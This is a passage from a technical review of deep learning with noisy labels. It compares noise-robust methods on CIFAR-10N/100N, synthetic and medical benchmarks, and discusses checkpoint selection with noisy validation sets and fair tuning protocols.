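Lakshya (2021), in *Behaviour of Sample Selection Techniques Under Explicit Regularization*, therefore tuned weight decay separately for each method, dataset and kind of noise. The comparison includes a plain network and four sample-selection methods. MentorNet here is a single network that selects its own small-loss images, and JoCoR trains two networks to agree. These are the CIFAR accuracies over the last ten epochs, averaged over three runs:

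| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% sym. | CIFAR-10, 50% sym. | CIFAR-10, 45% pair | CIFAR-100, 20% sym. | CIFAR-100, 50% sym. | CIFAR-100, 45% pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 59.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 | 37.6 | 22.9 | 25.1 |
| MentorNet | 58.4 | 45.4 | 39.7 | 47.4 | 37.5 | 27.3 |
| Co-teaching | 60.4 | 48.6 | 38.8 | 47.8 | 38.4 | 28.8 |
| Co-teaching+ | 58.4 | 49.9 | 39.8 | 49.3 | 40.4 | 30.1 |
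| JoCoR | 62.5 | 51.7 | 38.7 | 53.6 | 43.4 | 29.6 |

The plain network beat every selection method by more than 8 points on CIFAR-10 with pair noise, but it came last in all three CIFAR-100 settings, by up to 20 points. The 12 settings also included MNIST and a set of news texts. In eight of the 12, the ranking differed from the one Lakshya expected from earlier papers.

Network size may explain the contrast between the two CIFAR datasets. The CIFAR-10 network has two convolutional layers and about 62,000 weights, little more than one per training image, so it has limited capacity to memorise. The CIFAR-100 network has six convolutional layers. Selection should help more when a network can memorise easily.

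The changes in ranking are weaker evidence about weight decay. Lakshya compared the results with an expected order rather than with the same networks trained without weight decay, so the different architectures could also have changed the ranking. Some gaps are also smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 at 20% noise, all five methods are within about 4 points of each other, and the reported run-to-run error for the plain network is 4.7 points.

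*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) compares methods for finding wrong labels in a dataset. Tuning the methods' settings rarely changed their ranking on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. However, these experiments measured how well each method detects errors, not how accurate a classifier becomes after training on the noisy data.

### Baselines in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use very different cross-entropy baselines. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, cross-entropy scores 61.8% on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels and 49.7% on CIFAR-100N. The benchmark's leaderboard lists 77.7% and 55.5%, close to the SGD results of Morales-Brotons and colleagues. *ε-Softmax* (2025) reports the same figures and standard deviations as the leaderboard.

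The 61.8% baseline looks like the accuracy of a network that has fully memorised its training labels, since about 60% of the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels are correct. BEF, one of the new losses in the same paper, reaches 82.0% on these labels, which is 20 points above the paper's own baseline but only 4 above the leaderboard's. It is nearly 5 points below the 86.7% that Morales-Brotons and colleagues reached with plain cross-entropy and an EMA, although the networks and the choice of epoch may differ.

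*Learning with Noisy Labels [Re]visited* (Hudovernik, Rot and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the CIFAR-N benchmark. Its code has separate runs for the common benchmark and for the settings that each method's authors recommend, so readers can check how much a ranking depends on the training recipe. No one appears to have directly re-tested RegCE's claim yet by training every specialised loss with the same schedule, augmentation and EMA.

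## Human labelling errors: CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N

In the experiments so far, a program produced most of the wrong labels. To study human mistakes, Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid people to relabel the CIFAR training images for *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021). They left the test set unchanged and treated CIFAR's original labels as correct, so they could calculate the noise rate exactly.

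### How people relabelled CIFAR

Wei and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each CIFAR-10 task had ten images, paid three cents and had a two-minute limit. The 747 workers spent an average of 47 seconds on each one, or less than five seconds per image. The researchers rejected workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, but did not check answers against the original labels.

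Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image and one worker labelled each CIFAR-100 image, which produced these label sets:

| Label set | Label used for each image | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N aggregate | Majority vote, or a random pick if all three differ | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10N random 1, 2 and 3 | The first, second or third worker's label | 17.2%, 18.1%, 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10N worst | A wrong label if any of the three is wrong | 40.2% |
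| CIFAR-100N | The only worker's label | 40.2% |

The random sets are closest to an ordinary dataset in which one person labels each image. The worst set is partly artificial, because it uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one. For 78% of its wrong labels, the image's aggregate label is correct. All three workers gave the same wrong label to only about 0.5% of images.

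Mistakes still tend to fall on the same images. An aggregate label can be wrong only if at least two workers were wrong. If workers made mistakes independently, that would happen on 8.3% of images, but 9.0% of the aggregate labels are wrong. The error rate also depends on the workers. The images were split into ten random batches, and the share of wrong labels in the worst set ranges from 30% to 59% across batches. Because the split was random, harder images cannot explain the gap. Wei and colleagues suspect that more workers gave deliberately poor answers in the noisiest batch.

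For CIFAR-100N, workers saw enlarged images and chose one of 20 broad groups before choosing a class. They put 25.6% of the images in the wrong group, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the labelling errors. The usual asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100 flips labels only within groups, so it leaves out most of the mistakes people make.

### Confusable classes and ambiguous images

In CIFAR-10N, workers confused trucks and automobiles about 25% to 30% of the time, and they mistook animals mainly for other animals. The remaining errors are spread at low rates over the other classes, so the average pattern looks like a mixture of asymmetric and symmetric noise.

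Workers also chose some labels more often than others. Every CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, but "man" received at least 750 labels and "streetcar" about 200. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label is wrong. The robustness guarantee of Ghosh and colleagues does not cover these classes, because it requires the correct label to be the most common.

Some of these labels are wrong only by CIFAR's convention. Several photographs show a man holding a flatfish. CIFAR labels them "flatfish", but workers labelled them "man".

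To test whether errors depend on the image as well as its class, Wei and colleagues used a trained network to divide each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar images. If only the class mattered, the groups would have similar patterns of wrong labels. The patterns differed in every class except automobiles. On CIFAR-100N, about half of the classes showed a significant difference, though each group has only about 100 images, which makes differences harder to detect. The overall p-value for CIFAR-10N, about 10⁻³⁶, overstates the evidence because the calculation treats ten repetitions with the same human labels as separate observations.

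### Human errors against matched synthetic errors

Wei and colleagues then made a synthetic copy of each label set. The copy has the same transition matrix, but the errors fall on random images within each class. Any difference in accuracy should therefore come from which images are mislabelled.

They trained ResNet-34 networks for 100 epochs with standard augmentation and weight decay. ELR+ and DivideMix kept their own default settings. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over five runs:

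| Method | CIFAR-10 worst: human | Synthetic | CIFAR-100: human | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.7 | 86.7 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Forward correction | 79.8 | 86.9 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 80.7 | 87.1 | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Label smoothing | 82.8 | 86.7 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| Co-teaching | 83.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 | 59.6 |
| Early-learning regularisation | 83.6 | 81.9 | 58.9 | 60.0 |
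| ELR+ | 91.1 | 87.4 | 66.7 | 68.5 |
| DivideMix | 92.6 | 93.6 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

With plain cross-entropy, human errors lower accuracy by 9 points more than synthetic ones on CIFAR-10N's worst set, and by 4 to 6 points more on its aggregate and random sets. On CIFAR-100N the difference is 1.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

The order of the methods also changes. Cross-entropy beats Co-teaching and early-learning regularisation on the synthetic copy of the worst set, but trails both by about 6 points on the human labels. Across the eighteen methods with results for both versions, the rank correlation between the two orders is almost exactly 0, where 1 would mean they matched. DivideMix and ELR+ lead on both, but among the rest, methods that did well on the synthetic copy tended to do worse on the human labels. On CIFAR-100 the rank correlation is 0.92, so the matched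 synthetic noise predicts the order well there.

ELR+ beats plain early-learning regularisation by 7.5 points on the worst set and 7.8 on CIFAR-100N. Much of this lead probably comes from Mixup and weight averaging, the ordinary regularisers in ELR+.

### Do rankings from symmetric noise carry over?

The main losses rank in the same order on the worst label set of CIFAR-10N as Liu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. In both cases, early-learning regularisation ranks first, followed by generalised cross-entropy, forward correction and plain cross-entropy.

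The size of the gains is less reliable. At 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, generalised cross-entropy beat cross-entropy by 14 points and early-learning regularisation beat it by 20. On CIFAR-100N, at a similar noise rate, they beat it by only 1.2 and 3.4 points.

Recent papers report similar problems. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) tests a new method on the Animal-10N photographs. Several methods that do well on synthetic noise did worse there, and the paper suggests that some may be tuned to artificial errors. The new method reached 84.3% with a VGG-19 network, the same as Xu and Pang reported for NCSAM. In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026), two ways of scoring training examples ranked in the same order under every kind of synthetic noise but in the opposite order at 40% human noise.

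### How fast networks fit human errors

Wei and colleagues also tracked how many training images a ResNet-34 classified with more than 95% confidence, counting correct and wrong predictions separately. The network became confidently wrong more readily with human labels than with the synthetic copies, though they show this only as curves and give no rates. They attribute the difference to misleading images, which people mislabel and the network tends to misclassify in the same way.

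They call this memorisation, but their measure counts any confident wrong prediction, including errors the network has learned as a general pattern. The curves therefore show that networks fit human errors more easily, but not how much of this comes from memorising individual labels.

### The highest scores on human labels

Papers With Code 2's archived leaderboard *Image Classification on CIFAR-10N-Worst* ranks ProMix first at 96.2% accuracy, followed by PSSCL at 95.1% and PGDF at 93.7%, all without extra training data. On CIFAR-100N, HyperAI's *Learning With Noisy Labels On Cifar 100N* lists PGDF at 74.1%, ProMix at 73.4% and PSSCL at 72.0%. The semi-supervised version of RegCE falls in the same range on both datasets. ProMix dates from 2022 and PGDF from 2021, so newer methods may have surpassed them.

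These scores leave little room for improvement on the worst set. ProMix's 96.2% is higher than the 95.4% that DivideMix reached with clean labels in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Plain cross-entropy reached 92.9% with clean labels, so the leading methods must do more than cancel the effect of wrong labels. On CIFAR-100N, the best listed score is still below the 76.7% that plain cross-entropy reached with clean labels.

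Two papers from 2025 report much lower accuracies, partly because they use simpler training. With about 40% human label noise, Szczecina and colleagues raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.7% by pretraining on the images without their labels, which does not count as training from scratch. *Step-E* proposes a method for cleaning the data during training. In a single 60-epoch run on the aggregate labels, the method raised accuracy from 83.9% to 85.3%, while training on clean labels gave 85.9%. Wei and colleagues' plain network reached 87.8% on the same noisy labels, so training settings mattered more here than label errors.

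### Errors generated from degraded images

Human labels have a fixed noise rate, so researchers also generate instance-dependent noise. The 2026 benchmark *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (CILN) makes images harder to recognise by applying one of 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog or low contrast, at one of three strengths. Four trained networks then classify the degraded image, and one network's prediction, chosen at random, becomes the label. A dog at low contrast can look like a black cat and receive the label "cat". On CIFAR-10, the 45 combinations of corruption and strength produce noise rates from 8% to 75%.

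The comparison is with PL-IDN, an older benchmark in which imperfect networks label the original images. The CILN team trained plain networks, Co-teaching and DivideMix on both. In the runs below, training used the original images with the generated labels:

| Noise source | Wrong labels | Plain training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN, low | 10.8% | 84.4 | 85.6 | 69.2 |
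| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| PL-IDN, medium | 19.4% | 79.1 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9 | 84.3 | 67.6 |
| PL-IDN, high | 47.8% | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| Moderate pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |

Results on the two benchmarks agree at low and medium noise. At high noise, Co-teaching scores 2.5 points above plain training on PL-IDN but 16 points below it on both CILN settings.

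The paper explains this by arguing that a wrong label can suit the degraded image, so its loss is low and the small-loss criterion misses it. However, with pixel noise Co-teaching did about equally badly on the original images (44.9%) and the degraded ones (44.7%), so there must be another cause. Stronger dependence on the image does not explain the failure either, because by the paper's measure labels depend on the image slightly less in the low-contrast setting than in PL-IDN at high noise.

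A more likely cause is that many of the wrong labels name the same class. Pixel noise raises the share of images labelled "frog" by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label are frogs. If the classes were originally equal in size, about half of all the wrong labels are "frog". A network soon learns to give "frog" a high probability, so wrong frog labels probably have a low loss from early in training. In PL-IDN at high noise, the largest rise in any class's share is only 8 points.

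These failures may not predict how the methods handle human errors. The CILN labels most like human labels come from mild weather effects and small changes in brightness, contrast or compression, and Co-teaching still works in the mild settings tested. It also beats cross-entropy on the worst label set of CIFAR-10N. DivideMix's results are harder to trust, because it trails plain training by 13 to 15 points at 10% noise on CILN but led by 7 points on the aggregate labels of CIFAR-10N, at a similar noise rate. CILN has only 22,500 images per setting, and the paper does not report which network was used or whether training started from random weights.

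### Medical images

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* compares ten noise-robust methods with cross-entropy on seven datasets. All the networks are ResNet-50s, but the paper does not say whether they were pretrained, so the results are not clear evidence about training from scratch.

PathMNIST contains tissue images with generated errors. The other three datasets in the table have real errors: DRTiD and Kaggle DR+ contain photographs of the retina, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays. These are the accuracies at the best epoch:

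| Method | PathMNIST, 50% instance-dependent | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.6 | 61.5 | 70.7 | 43.1 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 90.4 | 58.9 | 66.1 | 49.0 |
| Co-teaching | 91.9 | 48.2 | 62.9 | 37.2 |
| DivideMix | 92.3 | 53.6 | 67.4 | 33.6 |

On the generated errors, all three noise-robust methods beat cross-entropy by at least 14 points. On the real errors, cross-entropy beats the ten methods in 29 of 30 comparisons, all except the one with symmetric cross-entropy on CheXpert. Cross-entropy loses much of this advantage by the end of training. Over the last five epochs, symmetric cross-entropy leads it on all three real datasets, by 0.3 to 9.7 points, but co-teaching and DivideMix still trail it on all three.

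Unequal class sizes explain part of the reversal. When the researchers removed images from PathMNIST to make some classes rare, Co-teaching's lead at 50% noise fell from 15 points to 6, and DivideMix's lead fell from 16 to 8. On DRTiD, a selection method called DISC misclassified almost every image outside the healthy class. Adding thresholds that depend on class size, label smoothing during warm-up and a more robust loss raised DISC's best accuracy from 48.2% to 62.6%, slightly above that of cross-entropy.

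### Specialists' errors in Noisy Ostracods

*Noisy Ostracods* (Hu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) studied 71,466 images of tiny crustaceans that specialists had identified. The researchers checked a fifth by hand and found problems in 5.6% of those. About 60% of these problems were faults such as poor photographs and broken shells, so only about 2% of the checked images needed a different label.

All the networks started from ImageNet weights. The table gives average results over five runs with a ResNet-50. The F1 score combines precision and recall and gives every genus equal weight, so it falls if a method does badly on rare ones:

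| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.8 | 76.5 |
| Co-teaching | 94.8 | 68.2 |
| SAM | 94.5 | 70.6 |
| DivideMix | 93.1 | 47.8 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 92.6 | 56.3 |
| PLM, which trains on parts of images | 96.7 | 74.1 |

Ordinary regularisers did no better than noise-robust methods. SAM lowered the F1 score by 6 points, and Mixup with CutMix lowered it by 20. The dataset had little label noise for them to counter, and the pretrained weights may already have given much of the protection against it. Blending images could also hide the small differences between genera. These results do not apply directly to networks trained from scratch, but they show that a regulariser that helps on CIFAR can hurt performance on a dataset with many rare, similar classes.

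### Errors that follow a learnable pattern

The regularisers in this reference mostly work by making it hard to fit single images. This protects a network only if its general patterns are right. Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 cat images, 200 of them long-haired, and that 200 cats carry the label "dog":

| | Long-haired cats labelled "dog" | Other cats labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
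| Errors clustered | 150 of 200 (75%) | 50 of 800 (6%) |

A network that doesn't memorise individual labels but can distinguish long-haired cats from other cats predicts the most common label in each group. It classifies every cat correctly if the labelling errors are evenly spread. If the errors are clustered among the long-haired cats, it classifies all of those as dogs, and its accuracy on cats drops to 80%.

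Stronger regularisation would not correct this. Crops and Mixup change each image, but the long hair and the label "dog" still appear together. Weight averaging cancels random movements of the weights, but 150 similar images push the weights steadily in one direction. In the linear model of Baek and colleagues, 1-SAM strengthens the gradients of the images the model fits best, which among long-haired cats would be the mislabelled ones.

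The experiments with generated errors described earlier support this account. In tests by Oyen and colleagues, mixup did worse when errors also depended on an image's appearance. Yuan and colleagues found that the wrong labels a model learns earliest do the most damage.

The evidence from human labels is more mixed. The 9-point gap between human and matched synthetic errors shows that it matters which images are mislabelled. Yet regularisers still help a great deal on the worst set, as the EMA did for Morales-Brotons and colleagues. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing gained 5 points with the human labels and nothing with the matched synthetic ones. It removed 23% of the classification errors with human labels and 26% with clean labels, so the gain on human labels looks like its usual benefit. It is unclear why that benefit disappeared with the synthetic labels.

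Regularisers may work on the worst set because most of its errors are mistakes that the majority of workers did not make, so similar images will often have correct labels. Human errors are still hard to identify individually. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) ranks training images by a measure of how much each contributes to memorisation. On CIFAR-10N's noisiest labels, the highest-ranked images were mostly mislabelled, but overall a wrong label ranked above a correct one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

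Noisy Ostracods contains a clear example of a labelling error that networks can learn as a rule. Specialists had used one label for a mixture of four genera, and about 75% of the images with that label belonged under another name. Hu and colleagues trained 14 kinds of network on nine tenths of the data and flagged an image in the remaining tenth if most of them predicted a different label. This found 92% of the errors outside the mixed class but only 6% of those inside it. The networks had not trained on the images they checked, so they could not have memorised those labels. They had learned the specialists' mistake from other images and applied it to these.

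## Choosing a checkpoint and settings without clean labels

Hu and colleagues checked part of the Noisy Ostracods dataset by hand, but most people who train on noisy data have no checked labels. They still have to choose a checkpoint (the saved weights from one epoch) and settings such as the learning rate.

### Scoring the best epoch

Song and colleagues describe accuracy on clean test images as the usual measure of robustness to label noise. This is a fair way to score a finished network, but it becomes unrealistic when researchers report the best epoch, because they have then also used the test labels to choose the checkpoint.

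Best-epoch scores favour methods whose accuracy peaks early and then falls. When Zhang, Cisse and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, Mixup beat standard training by 7.5 points at the best epoch and by 32 points at the end. The 7.5-point lead applies if people using standard training can find its best epoch, and the 32-point lead applies if they train to the end without looking for it.

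*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* therefore reports a third figure, the clean test accuracy at the epoch with the highest accuracy on a validation set with noisy labels. A practitioner without clean labels could choose the epoch in the same way.

### What noisy validation accuracy measures

Suppose symmetric noise makes a share η of the validation labels wrong, and a network has clean accuracy a on K classes. The network agrees with a label if both are correct, or if both name the same wrong class. Its expected noisy accuracy is therefore

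a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η/(K − 1).

Each extra point of clean accuracy adds 1 − ηK/(K − 1) points of expected accuracy on noisy labels, the same factor as in the result of Ghosh and colleagues for symmetric losses. The factor is positive when η is below (K − 1)/K, the same limit as in their result, so the network with higher clean accuracy also has the higher expected score. With ten classes and 40% of labels wrong, clean accuracies of 80% and 90% give expected noisy-label accuracies of 48.9% and 54.4%.

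The differences between networks shrink as noise rises, but the sampling error stays about the same. For ten classes, 5,000 validation images and a clean accuracy of 90%, the figures are:

| Wrong labels | Noisy accuracy | One clean point appears as | Standard error | Standard error in clean points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 54.4% | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 36.7% | 0.33 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
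| 80% | 18.9% | 0.11 | 0.55 | 5.0 |

A one-point clean difference is therefore hard to see at 40% noise and almost invisible at 80%.

Testing both checkpoints on the same images makes the comparison more reliable, because they share much of the sampling error. Suppose that at 40% noise one checkpoint has 89% clean accuracy and another has 90%, and that on 10% of the images one is right and the other is wrong. The worse checkpoint then gets the higher noisy score about 6% of the time if both are tested on the same 5,000 images, and about 29% of the time if each is tested on a separate set of 5,000.

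### How asymmetric noise can reverse a ranking

Take 1,000 cat images, of which 600 carry the label "cat" and 400 the label "dog". Two networks make different mistakes on them, unrelated to which labels are wrong:

| Network | Predictions | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 "cat", 100 "truck" | 90% | 54% |
| B | 800 "cat", 200 "dog" | 80% | 56% |

Network B is worse but scores higher, because predicting "dog" for an image of a cat matches the label 40% of the time and predicting "truck" never does.

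Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that a perfect classifier still has the highest possible noisy accuracy. Their theorem requires that label errors depend only on the class and that the correct label is the most common one in each class. Their proof also shows why the ranking of imperfect classifiers can change. Mistaking class i for class j lowers noisy accuracy by T_ii − T_ij per image, where T is the transition matrix. In the example, a "dog" mistake lowers it by 0.2 and a "truck" mistake by 0.6.

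They also bound the sampling error. With 1,000 validation images, a classifier's measured noisy accuracy has at most a 1% chance of exceeding its true value by more than 4.8 points. They call this bound very tight, but at 40% symmetric noise with ten classes, a 4.8-point difference in noisy accuracy corresponds to 8.6 points of clean accuracy. The bound also applies to a single classifier chosen in advance, not to the best checkpoint from 200 epochs.

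Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, proved that symmetric noise below the usual limit is the only kind for which accuracy on noisy labels picks the best classifier from every possible set. In their experiment with decision trees and 42% pair noise, the tree depth with the highest noisy accuracy was 18 points less accurate on clean labels than the best depth. When they trained a neural network on the same data, however, noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch.

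### Noisy validation sets in practice

Chen and colleagues trained a large residual network on CIFAR with 5,000 of the 50,000 noisy training images held out for validation. They used strong augmentation and dropout, except for generalised cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, which did better with crops and flips alone. The table compares the last epoch with the one that had the highest noisy validation accuracy, averaged over three runs at 40% noise:

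| Method | CIFAR-10 sym.: last | Selected | CIFAR-10 asym.: last | Selected | CIFAR-100 sym.: last | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 74.2 | 90.1 | 79.5 | 89.1 | 56.0 | 66.5 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 92.7 | 92.5 | 82.4 | 87.6 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
| Co-teaching | 92.2 | 92.4 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 71.6 | 72.3 |

Under symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, generalised cross-entropy beats plain cross-entropy by 18.5 points at the last epoch, but by only 2.4 at the epoch selected with a noisy validation set. Under asymmetric noise, it is 2.9 points ahead at the last epoch and 1.5 behind at the selected one. On CIFAR-10, selecting the checkpoint this way therefore achieves most of the improvement over plain cross-entropy that seemed to come from the robust loss.

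Augmentation increased the benefit of selecting an epoch rather than using the last one. With cross-entropy and 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, selection raised accuracy by 11 points without augmentation and by 16 with crops and flips, an increase in the gain of about 5 points. Strong augmentation increased the gain by nearly the same amount. Selection did not always help. On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise and no augmentation, the selected network reached 41.2% accuracy, while the network from the last epoch reached 42.3%.

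Chen and colleagues do not report the highest clean accuracy in each CIFAR run, so their results do not show how close the selected epoch came to it. On Clothing1M, selecting a cross-entropy network with a clean or a noisy validation set gave nearly the same accuracy (69.0% and 69.1%, respectively), but those networks started from ImageNet weights.

Toner and Storkey compared clean and noisy validation for classifiers trained from scratch on ten noisy datasets with six losses. Training stopped after ten epochs without improvement on the validation set. They report that noisy validation did as well as clean validation in 93% of settings. However, they count noisy validation as doing as well whenever the two error ranges overlap. This includes a case on handwritten characters where accuracy averaged 53.9% with noisy validation (standard deviation 27.9 points) and 75.1% with clean validation.

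Early stopping sometimes lowered accuracy more than noise in the validation labels did. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, all six losses did better when training ran to the end. Generalised cross-entropy reached 86.3% without early stopping, 82.5% with noisy validation and 82.1% with clean validation. The patience of ten epochs was probably too short, so training ended before accuracy had finished rising. Completing the run and then choosing among the saved checkpoints would avoid this.

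### Stopping without a validation set

Holding out images also leaves fewer for training. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposes Label Wave, which needs no validation set. After each epoch, it counts the training images whose predicted class changed since the previous epoch. This count falls while the network learns the classes. It rises when the network starts to fit wrong labels, because fitting them also disturbs its predictions on correctly labelled images. Label Wave averages the count over several epochs and keeps the checkpoint at the average's first minimum.

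The first experiment trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric label noise, using crops and small rotations as augmentation. Yuan and colleagues then varied the dataset, noise, network and optimiser. In their main results, the selected checkpoint's test accuracy was always within 1 point of the highest, even at 80% noise and on human labels. Two entries list a selected accuracy above the reported maximum, so at least those figures must contain an error or come from different runs.

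They also compared Label Wave with validation sets of different sizes. These are accuracies at 40% symmetric noise, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset and loss | 5% held out | 20% held out | Label Wave | Best test epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 80.29 | 78.94 | 81.61 | 81.76 |
| CIFAR-10, early-learning regularisation | 90.23 | 88.43 | 90.45 | 90.76 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 49.69 | 45.96 | 50.96 | 51.05 |
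| CIFAR-100, early-learning regularisation | 64.53 | 60.09 | 65.36 | 66.33 |

Much of Label Wave's lead probably comes from the extra training images, since accuracy falls steadily as the validation set grows. Morales-Brotons and colleagues avoided this loss by choosing the epoch on held-out images and then retraining on the full dataset. Yuan and colleagues did not test that approach, which takes about twice the computation.

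Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Label Wave may fail when very few labels are wrong or regularisation is strong, because the count may never rise. They add that early stopping may not be needed in those cases. Adding Mixup to their basic training widened the gap between the selected epoch and the best one from 0.15 to 0.71 points.

Their basic experiment also kept the learning rate constant. With a falling rate, fewer predictions would change because the steps are smaller, which could hide the minimum. Better training may matter more than a better stopping rule. Label Wave reached 81.6% with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, more than 8 points below what Chen and colleagues reached with a noisy validation set, a larger network, stronger augmentation and a learning-rate schedule.

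Researchers still disagree about when early stopping helps. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) presents a theory in which training has two stages and early stopping is beneficial in the first, before the network starts to fit the noise. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy on the wrong training labels first fell and then rose to 100% at every noise rate tested. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found little decline late in training on their cat-and-dog task, even with 80% random labels. But at the same share, the ten-class CIFAR-10 networks described earlier lost 37 points after their peak, so the two-class result is a poor reason to skip checkpoint selection.

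### Mislabelled subclasses

Early stopping relies on the network learning correct labels before wrong ones. *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies errors that break this order. In subclass-dominant noise, most images of one kind within a class carry the same wrong label. For example, an annotator might label most hairless Sphynx cats as dogs.

Bai and colleagues relabelled every landed airplane in CIFAR-10 as an automobile, which made only 2.7% of all labels wrong. A ResNet-18 learned these wrong labels at the start of training, so no early checkpoint separated them from the correct ones.

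For a larger test, they used the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100 as classes and moved labels from one original class in each group to the next group, so that whales became fish. The table compares this with other kinds of noise at the same 20% rate. The first row gives the highest test accuracy at any epoch. For the second row, they trained for 300 epochs, froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer on clean labels:

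| | Clean | Symmetric | Instance-dependent | Pair | Subclass-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best epoch | 85.2 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 68.5 |
| Final layer retrained on clean labels | 85.3 | 73.4 | 76.5 | 78.8 | 81.7 |

Under subclass-dominant noise, even selecting with a clean test set could not yield a good checkpoint. At a 20% rate, every whale is labelled "fish", so a network that learns the labels as a rule gets all the whales wrong and should lose a fifth of its accuracy. The observed accuracy of 68.5% matches this, as it is 80% of the accuracy with clean labels.

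A noisy validation set would give the wrong rule a higher score, because its labels contain the same mistake as the training labels. In the earlier example of errors clustered on long-haired cats, a network that classifies every cat as a cat matches 80% of the labels, while one that classifies all the long-haired cats as dogs matches 90%, even though it classifies fewer images correctly.

In the second row, the earlier layers still separated the whales from the fish, which suggests a remedy. Bai and colleagues' NoiseCluster trains for longer instead of stopping early. It then groups the images within each labelled class by their internal features, treats the largest group as correctly labelled and gives each smaller group the label of the nearest class. This could also relabel a correctly labelled minority of a class, such as Sphynx cats that look more like dogs than like other cats.

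### Tuning budgets

Settings can change a comparison as much as the choice of epoch. In *crowd-hpo*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) compared 13 methods for learning from crowd workers' labels on 35 datasets. On a set of news texts, the method that came first with default settings fell to fifth after tuning on clean labels, and the ninth-placed method rose to first. Of the 15 earlier studies they reviewed, only two had clearly tuned every method on every dataset, and none had clearly used noisy labels to do so.

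Tuning on noisy labels is feasible. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* tuned its classifiers this way because a clean validation set would itself require manual labelling. But each method being compared has to get the same number of tuning runs. If a method's settings make no difference and its accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 20 runs would score about 0.9 points above the average and the best of three about 0.4. A paper that gave its own method 20 runs and a baseline three, then reported the best score for each, would give its method an advantage of about half a point from the extra runs alone.

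### A fair protocol

A fair comparison of noise-robust methods would meet these conditions:

- Every method uses the same network, augmentation, optimiser and number of epochs, and the same extras such as an EMA.
- Every method gets the same number of trial settings, and noisy validation images decide between them.
- The final runs cover several draws of the noisy labels, with the same draws for every method.
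- The paper reports best and last accuracy, along with the accuracy at the epoch that the noisy validation set selects.

A shared training recipe can still favour one method, as α-MAE's results under two learning-rate schedules showed. The schedule should therefore be among the settings tuned for each method, within the same budget.

Recent papers meet some of these conditions, but none of those discussed above clearly meets all of them:

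| Paper | Conditions met | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* | All three accuracies, three random seeds | Unclear whether the networks were pretrained |
| Luong and colleagues | Same augmentation, three runs | One value of ρ for both SAM and SANER, which favoured SANER |
| Koyun | Same augmentation, eight runs in the main comparison, epoch chosen on validation images | Only 50 epochs, with weak baselines |
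| *SelectMix* | Best and last accuracy | Extra computation for the proposed method |
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues | Results under two schedules | Settings chosen at 80% noise and reused, augmentation not listed |
| Xu and Pang | Several kinds of noise | SGD and SAM results copied from another paper |

One likely reason is the number of training runs required. Testing ten methods under four noise conditions, with 20 trial settings and five final runs for each combination, would take 1,000 runs. Chen and colleagues' main CIFAR comparison, which covered four methods, took 288.
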